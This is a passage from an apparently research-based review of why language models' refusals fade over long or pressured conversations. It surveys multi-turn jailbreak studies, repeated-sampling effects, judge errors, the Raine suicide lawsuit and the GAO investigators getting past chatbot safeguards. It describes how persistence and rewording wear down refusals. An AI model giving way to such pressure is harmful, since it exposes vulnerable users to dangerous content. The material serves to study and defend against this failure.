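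Repeated prompting could still work in two ways. The model may give some ground, with each partial concession making the next more likely, which is close to the explanation Salmani and Lewis tentatively offered for their results. The user's persistence may also make an answer more likely by itself, because in much of what people write, someone who keeps asking eventually gets an answer, and a model trained on that text may have learned this pattern. The equation is compatible with either effect, so only measurements of real dialogue can show which is larger.

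Chance also matters more here than in the experiments, because the model's replies become part of its context. Two conversations could begin identically and diverge because the model happened to comply once early in one of them. The average over many such conversations might still change smoothly even if most of them changed abruptly.

Exchanges in a dialogue also vary in how much evidence they carry about whether this is the kind of conversation in which the assistant complies. Small talk may carry almost none, while a single turn that changes the apparent setting may carry a lot. Ten rewordings of one argument mostly repeat the same evidence, so counting them as ten separate arguments would overstate their effect. The number of exchanges is therefore only a rough proxy for the evidence term.

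Finally, Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the choice to two behaviours is a simplification. Models trained to give safe partial answers, such as GPT-5, can reply in many ways between refusing and complying. The basic idea that fixed weights supply both a starting tendency and a way of responding to context holds up best against these limitations, but the particular thresholds probably don't carry over.

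### Context as an implicit change to the weights

The Bayesian account describes a model's behaviour but does not explain how the network produces it. *Learning without training*, by Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google (2025), shows that a context acts, in one precise sense, like a change to the weights. This does not prove that prompts retrain a model, though it is easy to misread that way.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feedforward network then processes the result. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token x with no context, and A(C, x) its output when a context C comes first. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, W. Dherin and colleagues asked what change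 to W would have the same effect as the context, and found

ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms the formula. The denominator cancels, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², which leaves W[A(C, x) − A(x)]. Therefore (W + ΔW)A(x) = W·A(C, x), and the rest of the block receives exactly the same numbers as it would with the context present. For example, if W is the two-by-two identity matrix, A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 2), then ΔW has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to W turns (1, 0) into (1, 2).

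ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind that isn't all zeros. Of all the weight changes that reproduce the context's effect, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. In a ten-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues had trained on linear regression, the version with altered weights and no context matched the version with the original weights and the context to about one part in a million. Realistic blocks, which also pass their input around each layer, need an additional change to a list of constants. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and block, and to the normalisation steps that real models use.

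When the model runs, the computer calculates A(C, x) and multiplies it by the same W, without ever calculating ΔW. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because ΔW describes a different calculation that would have given the same answer. ΔW also depends on x, so each token has its own, and in general no single matrix can exactly replace a whole context. Once the conversation is cleared, A(C, x) becomes A(x), so the difference in the brackets is zero and so is ΔW. Fine-tuning instead saves one change to W that affects every token of every later conversation.

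Someone could deliberately turn a context into a lasting change, but that would take a separate procedure for editing the weights. Dherin and colleagues did this approximately in a one-layer model by finding a single matrix close to the separate updates for many different tokens.

The identity holds for any prompt, whether it strengthens refusals or weakens them, and even for a network with random, untrained weights, so it can't explain why refusals would fade. A second finding comes closer to an explanation. On regression problems, the implicit updates closely followed the changes that fine-tuning on the same examples would have made, and reduced the error in much the same way. If the same were true of language, a context full of compliant replies would act like a short round of fine-tuning on those replies, with an effect that lasted only as long as the conversation. But Dherin and colleagues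 tested their idea only on regression, as Innocenti and Achour did with theirs, and regression is very different from refusing a request.

### A tipping-point model from physics

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, published a different formula in the journal *Patterns*. It drew headlines in October 2026, including Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Like Bigelow and colleagues, they predict a tipping point, but they start from the geometry of attention instead of from probabilities.

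Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent each piece of text by a list of numbers, its average activation near the end of the network. B is the average over six sample phrases of desirable content, and D is the average over six phrases of undesirable content. P₁, P₂ and so on are the pieces of the conversation so far. The dot product of two lists, such as B·D, multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and it is large when the lists are long and point the same way. The model should then produce n* pieces of desirable content before it tips, where

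n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

rounded up, and never below zero. T is a constant set by the network's design. If the conversation so far is closer to D than to B, the top of the fraction is negative and undesirable content comes at once. If it is closer to B, desirable content comes first, and what happens next depends on the bottom of the fraction. When B·D is larger than B·B, each piece of desirable content draws the model towards D, and it tips after n* pieces. When B·D is smaller, desirable content reinforces itself and the model need never tip.

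Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with lists of two numbers. They set B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral question at (0.4, −0.3). With T at 1, a conversation that contains the question twice gives n* = 2. Adding two remarks at (0.2, 0.2), which point towards D, reduces n* to 1, while adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) raises it to 4. As in the Bayesian account, each piece of context shifts the outcome in one direction or the other.

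The two accounts disagree about the effect of the model's own good behaviour. For a Bayesian learner, every refusal in the context makes the next refusal more likely. In the physicists' model, a run of good answers can itself lead to a bad one, even when nobody pressures the model. A long context containing only refusals would be a good test, because only the physicists' formula allows the next refusal to become less likely. The accounts also differ over training. Johnson and Huo accept that alignment training could move B and D far enough apart that the model never tips between them, but they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to make tipping possible again.

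The evidence for the formula is weaker than the headlines suggested. Johnson and Huo put three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, to six small models with 124 to 410 million weights. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable content would come at once or after a delay. Always guessing "at once" would have been right in 13 cases, or 72%. A later preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), added a model with 12 billion weights and reported 19 of 21. It compared this result with a 50% chance of being right, which is much easier to beat than 72%.

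All seven are base models that never had refusal training. Johnson and Huo consider this a strength because it shows that tipping doesn't depend on safety training or its failures. But it also means the tests never measured whether a prompt can make a model stop refusing. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) adds controlled examples in which attention alone produces tipping, though other parts of the network may change its timing. These examples support the mechanism but don't show how often it operates in a refusal-trained model.

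The formula also has trouble with negation. In two of the 18 cases in the first study, the geometry marked the output as undesirable when its meaning was fine, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat". This is a serious weakness for studying refusals, since a refusal often names the thing being refused. Johnson and Huo couldn't calculate the formula for commercial chatbots because the companies don't publish activations. They could only point out that published tests of those chatbots show patterns the formula would predict.

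Johnson and Huo's most useful evidence for long conversations, which doesn't depend on the geometry, comes from their analysis of 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people whom such conversations had harmed. The share of undesirable content so far best predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length had one of 1.04, which is practically no effect.

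We would expect this under both the Bayesian account and the tipping formula, since both depend on what the context contains. Johnson and Huo also argue that the pattern rules out the explanation that some conversations simply stay on a bad topic, but that seems too strong. If certain users or subjects drew bad replies throughout a conversation, the earlier share of bad content would predict the next reply even if the context had no influence on it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same model the same request after different histories they had chosen.

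## How refusal rates change when a user keeps pressing

Few studies of persistent users control the conversation's history in this way. In most, a person or a second model keeps pressing for a harmful answer and a judge labels the replies. These studies can show whether refusals weaken under pressure but are much less able to show why.

### From the first reply to the fifty-first

Salmani and Lewis ran some of the longest conversations of this kind. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B with two opening requests. One was for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, and the other was for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the opening request without techniques such as encoded text. Llama Guard classified every reply.

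Depth measures a conversation's length by counting both speakers' turns, starting with the opening request at depth 0. The model's first reply is at depth 1 and the user's first follow-up is at depth 2, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

In the shorter of two experiments, the model and the simulated user each wrote two alternative messages at every turn, producing a tree with 2,048 paths by depth 11. Salmani and Lewis grew ten such trees for each model and request. Because the number of branches doubles at every turn, a complete tree is impossible at depth 101, so the longer experiment followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

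| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply (depth 11) | Safe at fifty-first reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

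The safe-response rate fell in all six cases, from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth (depth 11) and 15–44% at the 51st (depth 101). Most of the drop came early. Averaged over the six cases, the rate fell by 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by another 19 points over the next 45. A test of single replies would have missed this decline, but six replies would have been enough to catch most of it.

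The first-reply figures are imprecise because each tree contains only two first replies, or 20 across ten trees. Even if all 20 are safe, the true rate could be as low as about 86%. The later drops are much too large for this imprecision to matter. A more serious limit is that the experiment covers only two requests. Salmani and Lewis present it as proof that such a decline can happen, and don't estimate how common it is across harmful requests.

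### Pressure in medical conversations

Two other studies from 2026 used far more requests in much shorter conversations. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) started with 466 questions a patient might ask a chatbot, on topics such as harmful treatments, diagnosis and health misinformation. They followed each question with three messages pressing for an unsafe answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation of the safety policy), and they counted a score of 3 or more as unsafe.

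One study compared follow-ups that GPT-4o-mini wrote in advance with follow-ups it wrote during the conversation, based on the replies so far. The table gives the share of unsafe replies at each turn.

| Model and type of follow-up | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, written live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
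| Claude Sonnet 4.5, written live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Under live pressure, GPT-4.1-mini's share of unsafe replies rose from 35% to nearly 80%, with almost all of the increase coming at the first follow-up. About half of those first follow-ups did little more than restate the request, and the model often complied anyway.

The share of unsafe replies then levelled off, but the number of full violations, the worst kind, kept rising from 13 of 466 replies at the first turn to 23, 34 and then 38 at the fourth. That was still only 8% of replies, so most of the unsafe ones were partial violations.

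GPT-4.1-mini started with a high rate of unsafe replies because it was willing to suggest what illness someone might have. At the first turn, 69.7% of its replies to diagnosis questions were unsafe. It was hardly refusing those questions to begin with, so the categories where it started out cautious are better evidence of fading refusals. Unsafe replies rose from 6.1% to 61.6% for harmful medical advice, and from 15.0% to 83.8% for health misinformation.

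Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini had similar unsafe rates on the first turn, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. By the fourth turn, the rate was 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Testing the models only on single questions would not have revealed this gap.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, with user messages written in advance to draw out violations of the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

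That fall probably overstates how much refusals weakened. In the sample conversation that Liu and colleagues print, the user starts with a harmless academic question and asks for something clearly harmful only at the end. The model gets its top score at the first turn for answering that question well, since there was nothing to refuse. The declining median therefore reflects both requests that become more harmful and models that may become less willing to refuse them.

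The comparison between models is more reliable because they all received the same messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 at every turn and the two GPT-5 models stayed between 8 and 9, while several models specialised in medicine scored below 4 by the third turn. Liu and colleagues also compared their judges' scores with human scores on a sample of 327 replies, and the judges' average was within two points of the human score 76.5% of the time. That agreement is close enough to trust large gaps between models, but not small ones.

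### Commercial chatbots under attack

The widest test of commercial models comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need them. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They tried 2,006 single prompts on each model and, across all 15, a total of 6,986 attacks that could adapt over several turns.

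Across models, the attack success rate ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% per reply for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% per attack for multi-turn attacks. Between the single-prompt and multi-turn tests, the rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reached 88.3% under multi-turn attack, but 43.5% when Conley and Chang switched on its reasoning mode. In an earlier Cisco test of eight open-weight models, multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

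These pairs of numbers come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show a before and after. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, and Nova 2 Lite's rate was 7.9%, compared with 34.1% in the single-turn test. If the multi-turn attacks had started with the same prompts and then kept trying, the share that ever succeeded could not have been lower. The two tests must therefore differ in the difficulty of the attacks or in how Cisco counted them, as well as in the number of turns.

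The multi-turn figure also isn't a rate per conversation, because an average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly because they tended to work, tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that products normally add, and published no turn-by-turn rates. Their results are good evidence that multi-turn attacks succeed against commercial models and that a model's single-turn score is a poor guide to how often they succeed, but they can't show that any model refused less often as a conversation went on.

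In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to seek help with planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four gave information GAO judged feasible for that purpose, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the staff got around them with common techniques.

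In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, Brinsa (2026) writes that the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised follow-ups based on the answers. Brinsa also describes a letter in which OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found three, less than 1%, that fell short of its current policy. GAO counted the same test as a success for the attacker. OpenAI and GAO used different standards and different units, but the gap shows that a low failure rate per reply can look reassuring even when the user needs only one or two replies.

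GAO's four tests show that a determined person could get past the safeguards of major products in a working day or two. The tests had no comparison condition, so they don't show whether the earlier conversation weakened the refusals or the investigators found a wording that would have worked at the start.

### How much extra attempts can explain

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, lists three reasons why one attack may beat another: better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change course, or a larger budget of attempts. A larger budget can make an attack succeed more often without any change in the model.

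If each reply independently has a chance p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in K attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each reply has a 95% chance of being safe, a user has a 51% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply within 14 attempts and a 93% chance within 51, even though the chance of an unsafe reply is the same on every attempt.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that repeating a request can get past a model's refusals even without a conversation. They gave an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B, 50 harmful requests and had it answer each one 100 times, with the wording unchanged. None of their three judges found a success when the model gave only one reply per request. With 100 replies per request, half of the requests got at least one successful reply, according to a judge model that checks whether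 a reply gives specific and convincing help. If every request were equally risky, a success chance of about 0.7% per reply would produce this result.

Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, because each extra attempt gives both the model and the judge another chance to err. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one if all 100 replies were safe. Nguyen and colleagues noticed incoherent and irrelevant text among the replies. The success rate was 100% under their crudest judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

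The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On another model, one method led a second by 32 percentage points in the original set-up, but trailed it by 50 points when Nguyen and colleagues limited both methods to five replies per request. That limit also changed how the first method searched.

Extra attempts could therefore explain much of what GAO found and part of the difference between Cisco's two tests. They can't explain the decline in Salmani and Lewis, because the safe-response rate would stay flat if each reply were independent of the earlier ones. The decline also can't be explained by easier conversations dropping out, because every conversation ran to its full length whether or not the model had already given an unsafe reply.

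But a small departure from independence can produce a steep decline. Suppose a model that has refused so far has a 5% chance of giving way at each reply, and never refuses again after it gives way. The safe-response rate then falls to 74% by the sixth reply and 7% by the fifty-first. The decline comes from chance failures, which accumulate because each one stays in the context and shapes the replies that follow. The user's pressure does not become more effective against a model that is still refusing.

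The simplest form of this explanation, in which the model has the same chance of giving way at every reply and never recovers, doesn't fit the data. The average rate of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, which would require about a 12.5% chance of giving way per reply. At that pace, only about 0.1% of replies would still be safe at depth 101, but the actual average was 31%. The model must have recovered in some conversations, or been much less likely to give way in some than in others.

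Repeated prompting could still gradually wear down a model that is refusing, without making it forget its training. If so, developers should concentrate on countering the pressure. If models instead mostly lapse by chance and then keep complying, developers should concentrate on helping them recover after a lapse. The failure rate at each turn, among conversations with no failure so far, would distinguish the two. Salmani and Lewis don't report it, although they recommend that future evaluations record the time to the first unsafe reply.

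### Growing more cautious

Pressure doesn't always weaken refusals. In Sheoran and Hao's experiment, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies that were unsafe fell at every turn, from 31.8% to 4.1%, and its full violations fell from 11 at the first turn to none at the fourth. This may be because Claude increasingly recognised the user's manipulation, which it explicitly named in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. It could hardly have recognised a pattern of pressure without the earlier messages in its context, so those messages seem to have made it more careful in these conversations.

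The Bayesian account also predicts this when a conversation fills up with refusals. But it also has to explain GPT-4.1-mini, which faced the same simulated user and changed in the opposite direction. Sheoran and Hao suggest that one model treats a long exchange as a sign that the user is legitimate while the other treats persistence as suspicious, perhaps because they were trained differently. They call this a hypothesis because they observed only the models' behaviour.

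How often Claude gave unsafe replies also depended on who played the user. When a second copy of Claude did, the share of unsafe replies rose from 32.8% at the first turn to 49.4% at the second. The later turns of that test are unusable because the copy playing the user increasingly refused the role, and the software passed its refusals to the other copy as if the user had written them. It refused in 7.9% of conversations at the second turn and 53.9% at the fourth.

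The best result in the study came against a fairly weak opponent. It shows that a long adversarial conversation can strengthen refusals, so they don't always fade. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 might not have kept refusing a more skilful user for four turns, let alone fifty.

### Context, an adapting user or a mistaken judge

The safe-response rate may change from turn to turn for several reasons. The accumulated context may be influencing the model. The user may be learning what works and sending more effective messages, which would have succeeded just as well at the start. Or the judge may be labelling similar replies differently as the conversation grows.

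Salmani and Lewis tried to separate the first two by having Llama Guard label the simulated user's messages as well as the model's replies. If the user had become steadily more aggressive, more of its messages should have been unsafe as the conversation went on, but fewer were. Beyond a depth of about 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated roughly half or more of the user's messages as safe for much of the conversation, while the model's safe-response rate kept falling. Salmani and Lewis conclude that increasingly explicit user messages can't fully explain the decline, and that the pattern is consistent with an effect of the conversation history.

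Their conclusion is reasonable, but the test measures how harmful the user's wording is rather than how effective it is. As Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, a polite request to continue contains nothing unsafe and can still be very effective. The messages could therefore become less harmful and more effective at the same time. The trouble with Claude as an attacker points to a second problem. The simulated users were also refusal-trained models, so some of their "safe" messages may have come from a model that had stopped playing the user.

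The design also changes several things at once. At depth 101, the context is longer than at depth 1 and contains more repetitions of the request, more of the user's arguments and more of the model's own earlier concessions. Salmani and Lewis say they can't separate the effects of these changes, and they describe their finding as a decline under sustained persistence, not an effect of length.

Sheoran and Hao provide a cleaner test of adaptation, because they also used follow-ups prepared in advance, which could not respond to the model's replies. With these, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe replies still rose by 24 percentage points over four turns, compared with 44 points when the user wrote its messages live. More than half of the increase therefore did not require a user who adapts. This doesn't prove that the context caused the 24-point rise, because the prepared messages applied different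 kinds of pressure at different turns, and one of the later ones might have worked equally well in a new conversation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the strength of the refusal direction inside Llama-3-8B during multi-turn attacks (*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, ICML, 2026). In the final layer, it fell from 2.35 for a direct harmful request to 0.13 after the attack's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third.

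Nearly all of that drop came at the first turn, when there was hardly any conversation history. At that point, the change was mainly in how the attack presented the request. The later turns may have helped keep the refusal direction weak, but these numbers provide little evidence that a long conversation gradually weakens it.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed the turns before it. The model was less likely to comply when they shuffled the earlier turns, removed some of them, or inserted a refusal at any point. Since the final request stayed the same, neither better wording nor an extra attempt can explain these differences. This is the most direct evidence so far that the conversation's history itself affects whether a model refuses, and that a refusal left in the context makes another more likely.

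The same work suggests that conversation history explains only part of the attack's success. The full attack obtained a complete violation in 94% of conversations with Llama-3-8B on a standard set of 100 harmful requests. When Li and colleagues deleted the history, so that each turn reached the model as a separate prompt, the figure dropped to roughly 70%. Most of the attacks didn't need the earlier conversation, presumably because rewording the request and trying again was enough. Their software also edited the transcripts between turns, so the histories differed from those an ordinary chat would produce.

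Automated judges can differ enormously in how they label replies. For one type of attack, the crudest judge used by Nguyen and colleagues counted 96.0% successes per request and the strictest counted 2.7%, largely because many replies neither refused nor answered. A constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. To create a false decline, the judge's errors would have to increase as the conversation gets longer, which could happen if it reads the full transcript and labels a harmless reply unsafe because of the surrounding conversation.

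Salmani and Lewis recognise this risk and mention comparing labels based on the whole conversation with labels based on a single turn, but they give no figures for the comparison. If the true safe-response rate had stayed at 96%, Llama Guard would have had to mislabel about two-thirds of the safe replies at depth 101 to produce the measured 31%. An error that large seems unlikely, so Llama Guard's errors probably don't explain the whole decline, but they could have exaggerated it considerably.

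Sheoran and Hao avoided the problem by showing their judge only the latest message and the reply to it. Unsafe replies still rose, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a long transcript confusing the judge. But a judge that sees only one exchange can miss harm spread over several, and their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had also written the messages that prompted the replies.

### An experiment that would separate them

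A better experiment would keep the final request fixed, as Li and colleagues did, but compare a wider set of conversation histories. Researchers would first record long conversations with a persistent user, then reuse them unchanged so that nobody could adapt during the test. The final request would follow at least four histories: an empty conversation, a long harmless chat, a long conversation in which the model refused every time, and the same conversation with some of the refusals replaced by concessions.

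Making the last two from a single transcript is important because researchers who compared conversations in which a model conceded with ones in which it didn't might be comparing easy requests with hard ones. Swapping the replies within a transcript keeps the user, subject and length the same, and changes only what the model appears to have done.

To test whether the user had learned what works, researchers would also send each of the user's later messages in a new conversation, rewritten just enough to make sense alone. The results would differ depending on what caused the refusal rate to change.

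| Possible cause of the decline | After a harmless chat | After repeated refusals | After concessions | Late messages in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts only | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Length of the context | Less safe | Less safe | Less safe | No change |
| The user's repeated pressure | No change | Less safe | Less safe | No change |
| The model's own concessions | No change | No change or safer | Less safe | No change |
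| A user who learns what works | No change | No change | No change | Less safe |

The judge should see only the final request and the reply, and human reviewers should check a sample from every condition. If the decline in refusals appeared when the judge read the whole transcript but not when it read only the last exchange, and the human reviewers agreed with the second result, the judge would be the cause of the apparent decline.

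More than one of these causes may well be at work, and the mixture probably differs between models, as the contrast between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude suggests. Each model would therefore need its own test. Only about 140 replies per condition would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the safe-response rate from 95% to 85% at the 5% significance level. Those replies should come from many different requests, because 140 replies to a single request would mostly show how the model handles that request.

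## Long conversations in ordinary use

In the adversarial studies, someone was trying to get a harmful answer. Most people who talk to a chatbot for hours instead want company or help with a project, and some become distressed along the way. If safeguards weaken in these conversations too, the reason is unlikely to be that users are searching for wording that gets past a refusal.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's statement

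OpenAI published its statement about long conversations on 26 August 2025. The same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over their 16-year-old son Adam's death by suicide that spring. The Raines allege that ChatGPT acted as a suicide coach and systematically isolated Adam from his loved ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It was the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI.

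OpenAI did not name the family, but wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT "in the midst of acute crises" had led it to publish sooner than planned. The company said it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help, and that separate classifiers block replies that go against this training. It acknowledged that the training could degrade over a long exchange and that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

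A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. Users could therefore see more failures in long conversations even if only the classifier performed worse. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not explain what happens inside a model when its safety training "degrades".

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in late January 2026. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes how eight state attorneys general also sued in October, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. In *An update on our mental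 health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The plaintiffs' allegations are not evidence of why a model's behaviour changed. Internal test results would be much more useful, if the litigation brings any to light.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing ones where models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. When the conversations included requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, the updated GPT-5 was safer than an earlier model, and its safety held up better as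 the conversations got longer. This fits the August statement because it implies that conversation length had measurably affected the earlier model.

The other results compare the August and October versions of GPT-5 directly. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test of difficult conversations | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide: desired behaviour | 77% | 91% |
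| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms: desired behaviour | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot: desired behaviour | 50% | 97% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions: no disallowed content | 80.5% | 89.0% |

These are large improvements, but none of the four rows separates short conversations from long ones. A model that improves everywhere will also improve in long conversations, even if its safety still declines at the same rate from the first message to the last.

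The 95% figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement does not define reliability. If it means 95% of replies are acceptable, and failures are independent, 87% of conversations with 40 replies would contain at least one failure. If it means 95% of conversations are acceptable, the model is far safer. Even clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

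OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, so even a small failure rate could affect many of them. OpenAI chose which results to publish. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them.

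### Less attention to what came first

One candidate cause is that a model pays less attention to its instructions as text accumulates. For each new token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The weight on token i is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant that token is. The weights always add up to 1, so every new token competes with the old ones for a share.

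If a developer's instructions take up 500 tokens and all attention scores are equal, the instructions get half of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 1% in a context of 50,000. Training can offset this by giving instructions higher scores. To keep half of the attention in the longer context, the instructions would need scores about 4.6 higher than those of the other text.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier experiment, in which models assigned a character in their system prompt became significantly less faithful to that character within a few turns. The researchers attributed the change to "attention decay".

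Fading attention can explain why a standing safety instruction loses its effect, but refusal training is in the weights, not in text the model could stop attending to. Fading attention could still produce the failure in OpenAI's example. If a user mentions suicidal intent early on and asks something ambiguous hundreds of messages later, a model that pays little attention to the early message may treat the later question as harmless, even though it would still refuse a request it recognised as dangerous. This explanation is fairly easy to test, because restating the early message should restore the safe answer.

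### Earlier concessions and repeated disagreement

A model also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In the multi-turn attacks described earlier, inserting a refusal into the history made the model less likely to comply at the end. In an ordinary conversation, a history of agreement could make it more likely to comply, even if no single reply breaks a rule. Agreeing that someone's theory is interesting is harmless, but after a hundred such replies the context is strong evidence that this assistant agrees with this user.

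The user may also object to the model's caution without intending to defeat a safeguard. For example, someone who doesn't want to hear about a hotline again might say so several times. Researchers at the University of Arizona tested similar pressure about facts on seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They repeated false statements during conversations and, in a separate test, argued with the models more and more insistently.

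All seven models were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, according to the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, much as models in the medical conversations went from safe to unsafe and back. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

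A model that gives up a correct fact under pressure might give up a refusal in the same way, but the study didn't test that. Developers train models specifically to refuse, whereas a model may have seen little about an obscure fact. Changing an answer can also be useful. Four of the models corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance.

### How researchers found the assistant axis

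Developers train a model to play a helpful and harmless "assistant", and refusing is part of that character. A model that slips out of character might stop refusing even if nobody has argued against its refusals. Lu and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

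The researchers started with 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. The model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, producing 1,200 replies per role. A judge model discarded replies that didn't express the role, and they averaged the activations over the rest to get a point for each role in the model's activation space.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along it were very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's ordinary replies, written without a role to play, lay almost at the consultant end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other leading directions.

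To measure this more directly, the researchers defined the assistant axis as a difference between averages, as in the search for the refusal direction:

v = (average activation as the ordinary assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

Projecting a reply's activations onto v shows how close the model is to its usual character.

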